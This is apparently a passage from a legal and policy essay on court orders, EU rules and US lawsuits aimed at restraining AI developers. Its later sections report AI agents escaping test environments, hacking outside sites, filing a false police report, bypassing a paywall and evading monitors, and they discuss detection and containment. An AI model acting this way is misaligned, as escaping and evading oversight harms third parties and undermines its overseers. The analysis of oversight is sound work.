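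A slow decision can still have an effect. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct its breaches of the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). By then X was contesting the fine in court.

The Commission can act before it finishes an investigation, as it did after Meta banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp and then let them back for a fee. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission found a risk of serious and irreparable harm to the market for AI assistants. It ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms, including free service messages, for up to three years while the investigation continues. The Commission opened the case in December 2025 and published the full decision in October 2026, so the order took less than eleven months.

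That is quick for a competition case but slow compared with the 35 days Offlimits waited in Amsterdam. The order protects AI companies' access to customers, but the Commission has announced no comparable measure to protect people from Grok's images. It has the power to order one under the Digital Services Act, so a gap in the law does not fully explain the delay.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had powers over the models themselves. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities had begun to enforce the AI Act. For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand documents, test the model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,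 whichever is higher.

These powers address two weaknesses of the Amsterdam procedure, in which Offlimits had to test Grok from the outside and could protect only people in the Netherlands. The Commission can demand access to a model and act for the whole EU, but it cannot switch off a server in California either. If a provider refuses to withdraw its model, the Commission needs assets it can reach or national authorities that can cut off access.

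### A new ban and the old websites

The EU's ban on nudification tools may help courts as much as regulators. The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), forbids companies to offer AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. It also forbids anyone to use such systems in the EU. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover.

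People can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban "directly in court", according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. A claimant like Offlimits would no longer have to rely on data protection law and the general rule on wrongful acts. The ban also protects anyone identifiable in an image, wherever they live, but it could still leave a gap when both the user and the system are outside the EU.

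Legislation took longer than any court. The EU's ban on nudification tools is part of a package that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) calls the package's passage a sprint, but the package entered into force only on 27 July 2026, and companies had until 2 December to comply with the ban.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after that deadline. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the result is unsurprising because a small website with a hidden owner has no European subsidiary to fine and no reputation to protect. Authorities will probably have to act through the companies that help people find or pay for such sites.

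On the first day of the ban, the Commission sent Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta requests for information under the Digital Services Act, asking how they keep such apps from spreading. Nobody had to remove anything yet. A national judge hearing a claim about a specific app could order its removal sooner.

### How large a market must be

Exclusion puts pressure on a provider only if the provider wants to stay. Let *s* be the country's share of the provider's worldwide profit, *q* the proportion of that profit a block would really stop, and *k* the share of worldwide profit that obeying would cost. Leaving fines and reputation aside, the provider obeys when

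*k* < *q* × *s*.

If a provider earned 1.1 percent of its profit in the Netherlands and a block would stop 80 percent of that, it would accept a worldwide change that cost it up to 0.88 percent of its profit. It might give up an undressing function to avoid the block, but it would leave the Netherlands rather than withdraw its main model everywhere.

A country's size no longer matters when the change applies only in that country. If switching off the function for Dutch users costs the provider 10 percent of its Dutch profit and a block would cost it 80 percent, the provider should obey whether the country has 18 million people or 180,000. A small state can therefore get a local change much more easily than a global one, at least if the provider believes the threat.

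One can roughly estimate the money at stake by assuming that a provider's sales in each country are proportional to that country's share of the world economy. The first sales column uses the reported rate for xAI's AI business in late 2025.

| Market | Approximate share of world output | Daily sales at $430 million a year | Daily sales at $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 0.4% | $4,700 | $110,000 |
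| Netherlands | 1.1% | $13,000 | $300,000 |
| Indonesia | 1.2% | $14,000 | $330,000 |
| Brazil | 1.9% | $22,000 | $520,000 |
| European Union | 18% | $210,000 | $4.9 million |

On these figures, a complete Dutch block would have cost xAI about $13,000 a day, while the Amsterdam penalty is about $115,000 a day. A block would cost more than the penalty only for a provider with sales above about $3.8 billion a year. But the state can impose a block without collecting any money, so a company with no Dutch assets may take a loss of $13,000 a day more seriously than a penalty it never expects to pay.

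X had reasons beyond sales to send representatives to a meeting in Malaysia. Obeying required little change, because X had already announced most of the restrictions, and it probably also wanted to stop other governments from copying the block. Ten countries with Malaysia's share of sales would together account for 4 percent of the provider's business, and the risk of being blocked in all ten could justify a worldwide change that none of them could obtain alone.

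The EU is the clearest case of a market large enough to influence a global product. If exclusion from the EU were 80 percent effective, a provider would lose more from it than from making a change that cost up to about 14 percent of its worldwide profit. A Dutch judge acting alone cannot exclude a provider from the whole EU, but a Dutch ruling could encourage the Commission or other national courts to act.

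A state also has to consider that exclusion would deprive its students and companies of a useful tool, and might provoke retaliation of the kind the United States used against Moraes. If the provider left, it would no longer have Dutch sales to protect, so it would have less reason to obey Dutch orders about users abroad.

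## Suits in the developer's home country

A provider can leave the Netherlands if Dutch orders become too expensive, but it cannot easily leave the country where it keeps its engineers, money and servers. A court there can order the engineers to change a model or switch it off. If they refuse, the court can fine the company, collect the fine from bank accounts within its reach and, as a last resort, jail the company's managers. Users in every country depend on those engineers and servers, so the change affects all of them even though the court enforces its order only at home.

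American judges have already made OpenAI obey several narrow orders. In June 2025 a federal judge in California told it to stop marketing a new hardware venture as "io", after a startup called IYO complained that the name was too close to its own. OpenAI took down the venture's publicity (AP's *OpenAI scrubs mention of Jony Ive partnership after judge's ruling* (2025)). An appeal court upheld the order that December, and the judge extended it in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026)). In February 2026 another judge barred the company from using the name "cameo" in its video generator Sora (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026)).

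A woman alleged that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. In her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), dated 10 April, she asked a San Francisco court to cut him off from all OpenAI products and make the company ensure that he had no new accounts. She also wanted OpenAI to notify her if he tried to regain access, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026). On 13 April the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order only stopped it from restoring access before the hearing.

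### ChatGPT's deleted conversations

A much broader order came in a federal case in New York, where The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI. The publishers feared that OpenAI was deleting conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

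For 136 days, a judge in Manhattan required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, as evidence for a lawsuit. OpenAI normally erases deleted conversations within 30 days. The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most software developers who used the models through OpenAI's programming interface. It exempted the Enterprise and Edu versions, and businesses whose contracts said that OpenAI would store nothing. The judge made no general exception for users abroad, so if someone in Berlin deleted a conversation from a covered version, OpenAI had to keep it even if that person had no connection to the lawsuit.

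OpenAI complained that the order made it break its privacy promises. To justify keeping the data, it could cite the GDPR's exception for data needed in legal claims, but it is doubtful that a dispute over newspaper articles required it to keep every European user's conversations, including those about recipes and medical questions. The GDPR also restricts the recognition of foreign court orders to disclose personal data. That rule did not settle the matter, because Judge Wang had at first ordered only storage and did not need a European court to recognise the order.

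A more senior judge upheld the order in June. In October Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations after 26 September, except those from certain accounts the publishers had flagged. The publishers could still use the logs OpenAI had already saved. In November she ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the senior judge upheld that order in January 2026.

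OpenAI obeyed the order, which required some extra storage and caused the company a good deal of embarrassment. Judge Wang could issue it without deciding whether ChatGPT was dangerous or what OpenAI's engineers should build next, both of which a judge must decide when asked to stop the development of a model.

### Musk's request

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and by then ran a competitor, asked a federal court in Northern California for a preliminary injunction against further steps to move the company from non-profit to for-profit control. He did not ask the court to halt OpenAI's models, though the case is often mentioned as an early attempt to restrain the company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025.

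The judge thought it was a toss-up whether Musk's donations had come with an enforceable promise that OpenAI would remain a charity, so she did not find him likely to succeed. But she wrote that using the public's money to turn a charity into a business would cause irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* notes that several commentators interested in AI safety therefore considered the decision much worse for OpenAI than the headlines suggested.

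OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025, before any trial. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments that included safety oversight. Refusing interim relief can thus decide the practical outcome even if the judge takes the claim seriously. Public officials may also get more by negotiating than a rival would through a lawsuit.

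### Florida's motion

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites the company's users in Florida to establish the court's jurisdiction over it. The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, public nuisance and breaches of the state's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Uthmeier alleged that OpenAI had called ChatGPT safe while failing to warn people of its dangers.

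OpenAI moved the case from state court to federal court. Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) reports that Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to cause delay. The federal court sent the case back in September, after about two months, without deciding anything about ChatGPT.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what he wants OpenAI to stop doing:

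- developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT
- collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent and other safeguards
- misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is
- making ChatGPT seem human, for example by having it write in the first person
- prolonging conversations to keep users engaged

The first request, the one that made headlines, would let OpenAI continue, but only if an independent party provided guardrails. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* calls these "third-party guardrails". The request would still have worldwide effect, because OpenAI does not develop a separate model for Florida.

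The motion describes OpenAI as having publicly endorsed such an order: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This is not quite fair, because a chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down without wanting a court to slow down only his company. According to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), OpenAI replied that policies should "apply to the entire AI industry", and it had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Uthmeier can use the pause as proof that stopping is feasible, while OpenAI can argue that the pause has removed any urgency. A judge might reasonably answer that OpenAI can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

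No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December, 68 days after the filing. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists it as under deliberation.

### Four nonprofits in San Francisco

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in state court in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

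The nonprofits base their claims on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows an injunction against business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice can be unlawful because it breaks another law. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, such as computer systems. These allegations are close to the state's definition of a nuisance, an old legal category that covers things like factory smoke and polluted streams.

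Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens by describing how hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments in July. The agents reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI did not discover this until days later. Florida relies on the same event and several similar ones.

| Incident | Developer of the agent | Who relies on it |
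|---|---|---|
| Escape in July and hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | OpenAI | Both |
| Access to an Australian government health data site | OpenAI | Both |
| Attack on RubyGems, a service for programmers | OpenAI | Florida |
| Attempted hacks of US government websites | OpenAI | Florida |
| Attempted hack of the University of New Mexico's digital library | OpenAI | The nonprofits |
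| False report to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic | The nonprofits |
| Bypassing a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data | Anthropic | The nonprofits |

*Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that some of these incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge. Both suits also mention a far larger number of incidents that companies are still investigating. Axios had put the number at tens of thousands for OpenAI and Anthropic, including cases in which agents avoided their monitors or set up message boards. But Walker and Lotz add that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

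The incidents are a rather poor match for the requested order, because existing models caused them and the nonprofits want to freeze new ones. If the nonprofits won, the agents that got into the Australian site could keep operating, and the freeze would only stop the companies from replacing them with more capable ones. Google, Meta and SpaceX can also object that the complaint's opening examples all involve their competitors.

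The companies did not immediately comment when the nonprofits sued. No request for an interim injunction has been reported. Without an injunction, the companies can continue the challenged conduct until the trial ends, which may take years.

### Standing and imminent harm

An attorney general can sue under Florida's consumer law without having suffered any loss. Private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers of AI, which may be enough. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to one of Aetna's policies. Such work counts only if it was not simply preparation for the lawsuit. The nonprofits will need to show an equally specific use of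 resources for each company. A hospital whose network an AI agent had broken into could show a loss much more easily.

Plaintiffs who have standing must still show before trial that the danger is serious, and courts are wary of predictions of catastrophe. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which they feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The Ninth Circuit ended the case in 2010 because their fear was speculative and the American government did not control the collider.

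The AI plaintiffs have better evidence, since agents have escaped and the companies themselves warn of disaster. The complaint cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That statement is more useful in court than the quotations about the end of the world, because in it Anthropic practically concedes that money could not repair the harm.

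The complaint also cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The estimate doesn't specify a period. If the risk were spread evenly over 20 years, the chance of disaster in the 18 months before a trial would be about 2 percent, far too low for the federal test. California judges have more freedom because they can let a stronger case make up for less interim harm, or the reverse.

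### Wording the order

A freeze on "new AI models" would be hard to enforce because developers release small updates all the time. Read literally, it could also stop engineers from repairing a safety fault by further training, since that produces a new set of weights. The phrase "independent safety guardrails" leaves open who counts as independent, including whether an expert paid by OpenAI would qualify.

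A company must be able to tell from an injunction what it may not do, or a judge cannot fairly punish it for contempt. The plaintiffs could make the wording more precise by naming a training run, setting a limit on computing power or listing tests that a model must pass. They would then have to defend the specific restriction with technical evidence, most of which the companies hold.

### Speech

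Florida's requests differ greatly in how far they restrict speech. An order that ChatGPT not use the word "I" would restrict what it writes, and OpenAI would certainly invoke the First Amendment. The requested ban on minors also faces an unfavorable precedent, since in 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. The First Amendment gives little protection to a false claim by OpenAI that ChatGPT is safe, because states may prohibit misleading advertising.

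Development is harder to classify, because companies can argue that training is itself expressive. But ordering OpenAI to test its agents behind a secure barrier would hardly restrict speech. The boundary is still unsettled. The widow of one victim of a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in the case (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

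### Federal law and other states

*Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to keep the Florida case in federal court partly because the judge found no "complete preemption". Complete preemption, which is rare, means that federal law governs a field so thoroughly that a state claim in it counts as a federal one. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims, such as those about children's data, which a federal statute already covers.

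The companies have little federal law on AI in general to rely on. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws. President Trump ordered the Justice Department that December to challenge such laws, but a president cannot cancel them by executive order. If Congress regulates AI development in 2027, the companies' argument that federal law overrides state law could become much stronger, depending on how much room the new law leaves to the states.

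Florida also has to explain why its court should decide how a company in San Francisco develops models for the whole world. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that a state may not punish a company in order to change conduct that is lawful in other states. But in 2023 the Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farmers were in other states. By that logic, Florida could probably set conditions for offering ChatGPT in Florida. An order about development goes further, and a judge might well grant the local parts of the motion and deny the rest.

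The nonprofits avoid most of this problem by suing in California, where most of the companies have their headquarters and make the decisions in dispute. If OpenAI ignored a Florida injunction, the attorney general could pursue its Florida income. But he might struggle to get a California court to enforce a temporary order, because the constitutional duty to respect other states' judgments applies mainly to final ones.

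### Security and appeals

California normally requires private plaintiffs to put up security before an injunction takes effect. If a freeze cost each of the five companies $10 million a day and the trial was 18 months away, their combined losses would exceed $27 billion. Four nonprofits could not guarantee even a thousandth of that, so the judge would have to accept a small sum or leave the companies free to continue. Florida has an advantage because its courts can excuse the state from giving security.

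Under California law, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires the defendant to act, but not one that only forbids something. A ban on training new models would therefore probably remain in force during an appeal unless a higher court intervened, while an order to build better safeguards would be suspended until the appeal ended. This gives plaintiffs a reason to ask for a ban, even though it is the cruder remedy.

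Higher courts do intervene when the stakes are high. In August 2020 a judge of the same San Francisco court ordered Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors. California's attorney general and three cities had sued the companies, partly under the Unfair Competition Law. Both companies threatened to shut down in the state, and an appeal court suspended the order ten days after the ruling. The appeal judges upheld the injunction in October, but in November voters approved an exemption that the companies had paid to promote. The injunction never took effect, even though the defendants were local and the state was suing them.

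### Nineteen days under export controls

The American government has shown that it can have a model withdrawn much faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had described government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice.

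Export law gives the department powers that no claimant has. It does not have to prove a case in court or put up security before telling an individual company that it needs a licence, and Congress has exempted most such decisions from ordinary judicial review. The company also depends on the same officials for future permissions, so it has a strong reason to obey.

The withdrawal shows that a leading developer can remove a finished model if it has to, but it is a poor example for courts to follow. Officials who can act without a public hearing can also act, or stop acting, for political reasons, and people harmed by a model cannot make the department do anything. A judge has to publish reasons that the losing side can challenge, which is one reason Florida has waited more than three times as long for an answer as Anthropic waited to get its models back.

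### Agents that nobody is watching

An order against hacking is of little use if the people bound by it do not know the hacking is happening, a difficulty that did not arise with Grok's images. In the Amsterdam case, a user asked for each prohibited image, and the company could refuse. In the July escape, OpenAI's agents acted on their own, and the company learned of it days later.

The delay in shutting down escaped agents can matter more than the number of agents. If 300 agents each attack ten computers an hour, they make 288,000 attempts in four days, but only 750 if an alarm shuts them down after 15 minutes. A judge who wants to reduce the damage should therefore order OpenAI to detect escapes quickly and cut off the agents' access as soon as an alarm sounds. The judge could also require OpenAI to keep full logs and warn the victims within a day.

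OpenAI can carry out these duties, and an expert can check them by staging an escape. Such a drill can reveal a breach of them before anyone gets hurt, and if the alarm fails, the penalty can start that day. But monitoring will miss some agents, particularly those that try to avoid it, as agents did in some of the reported incidents. For the most capable agents, a judge might have to require that tests run on machines with no internet connection.

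### One irreversible event

Daily penalties depend on disobedience lasting long enough to become expensive. At the Amsterdam rate, a company owes €100,000 on the first day, whether that day's harm is one image or an epidemic. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, the judge can raise the penalty afterwards, but that won't stop the virus from spreading.

A record with no catastrophes is not very reassuring either. If investigators examined 20,000 agent incidents and found no catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as one in every 6,700 incidents, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. At that rate, the next 20,000 incidents would very probably include at least one catastrophe, though nothing in the record suggests the rate is actually that high.

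The best reply is that a court can act on an earlier step, when the developer still has full control.

| Stage | What a judge could order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No run above a stated size until an outside expert has approved the precautions | Nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do |
| Testing | No internet access for agents, with drills to check the barrier | Some abilities are hard to test offline |
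| Release | No release until outside testers have finished agreed tests | The developer can still use the model internally |
| Use | Restriction or withdrawal of the model | Too late if one use is enough to cause the harm |

A penalty attached to an early step works normally again, because an unapproved training run lasts for weeks and the company owes more each day. The table also shows why a ban on release would not have been enough in July. The agents escaped from inside OpenAI, so the danger began with testing.

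American judges have stopped a release before any harm occurred. In May 1984 a federal judge blocked the first planned outdoor trial of genetically modified bacteria, which University of California scientists wanted to spray on potato plants to protect them from frost. The government had approved the trial without properly studying the environmental risks. In 1985 an appeal court upheld the block but overturned the judge's broader ban on approving other experiments of this kind. The field trial took place in 1987. The plaintiffs only had to prove that officials had skipped a legally required step, not that the bacteria were dangerous. AI plaintiffs struggle in large part because they have no equally clear federal duty to rely on.

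Whether the risk justifies a pause depends partly on the costs. If a six-month pause would cost $9 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the pause is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.9 percentage points. But no witness can measure a change that small, and a judge who accepted this reasoning without evidence could halt almost any new technology. A testing barrier costs far less, so even a slight reduction in risk would justify it.

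### Developers beyond the court's reach

The companies' most obvious argument is that if a court stops them, someone else will build the same thing. Florida's motion would restrain only OpenAI, leaving Anthropic and Google free to overtake it. The San Francisco suit covers all three, but American judges have little power over a laboratory whose staff and computers are all in China. President Trump has encouraged rapid development to stay ahead of China.

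An injunction against one publisher cannot stop everyone else who has the same knowledge, as a case about the hydrogen bomb shows. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the bomb works. He accepted that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, but thought that a mistake in its favour could open the way to nuclear annihilation. About six months later, in September, a small newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case.

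If a court ordered American developers to pause and foreign developers carried on at the same speed, the pause would delay the world's most advanced models by the length of the pause or of the American lead, whichever is shorter. With a six-month lead, a three-month pause would delay them by three months. A one-year pause would delay them by only six months, and after that the most capable models would belong to developers over whom the court has no authority. The actual delay could be longer, because foreign laboratories learn from American models, or shorter, if researchers move abroad to escape the pause.

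This is a reason to prefer short orders with regular reviews to an open-ended freeze, but it does not show that an order is pointless. The federal government made a similar objection in a climate change case, arguing that cutting emissions from American cars would achieve little while China and India polluted more. The Supreme Court answered in 2007 that a domestic cut would slow the global increase "no matter what happens elsewhere". The analogy is imperfect because climate harm depends on total emissions, whereas a single reckless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

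Foreign competition is a much weaker objection to an order aimed at a particular danger. If OpenAI's agents keep breaking into hospitals, a secure testing barrier in San Francisco protects the hospitals from those agents, whatever a laboratory in Beijing does. OpenAI can also keep training with the barrier in place, so it loses little of its lead.
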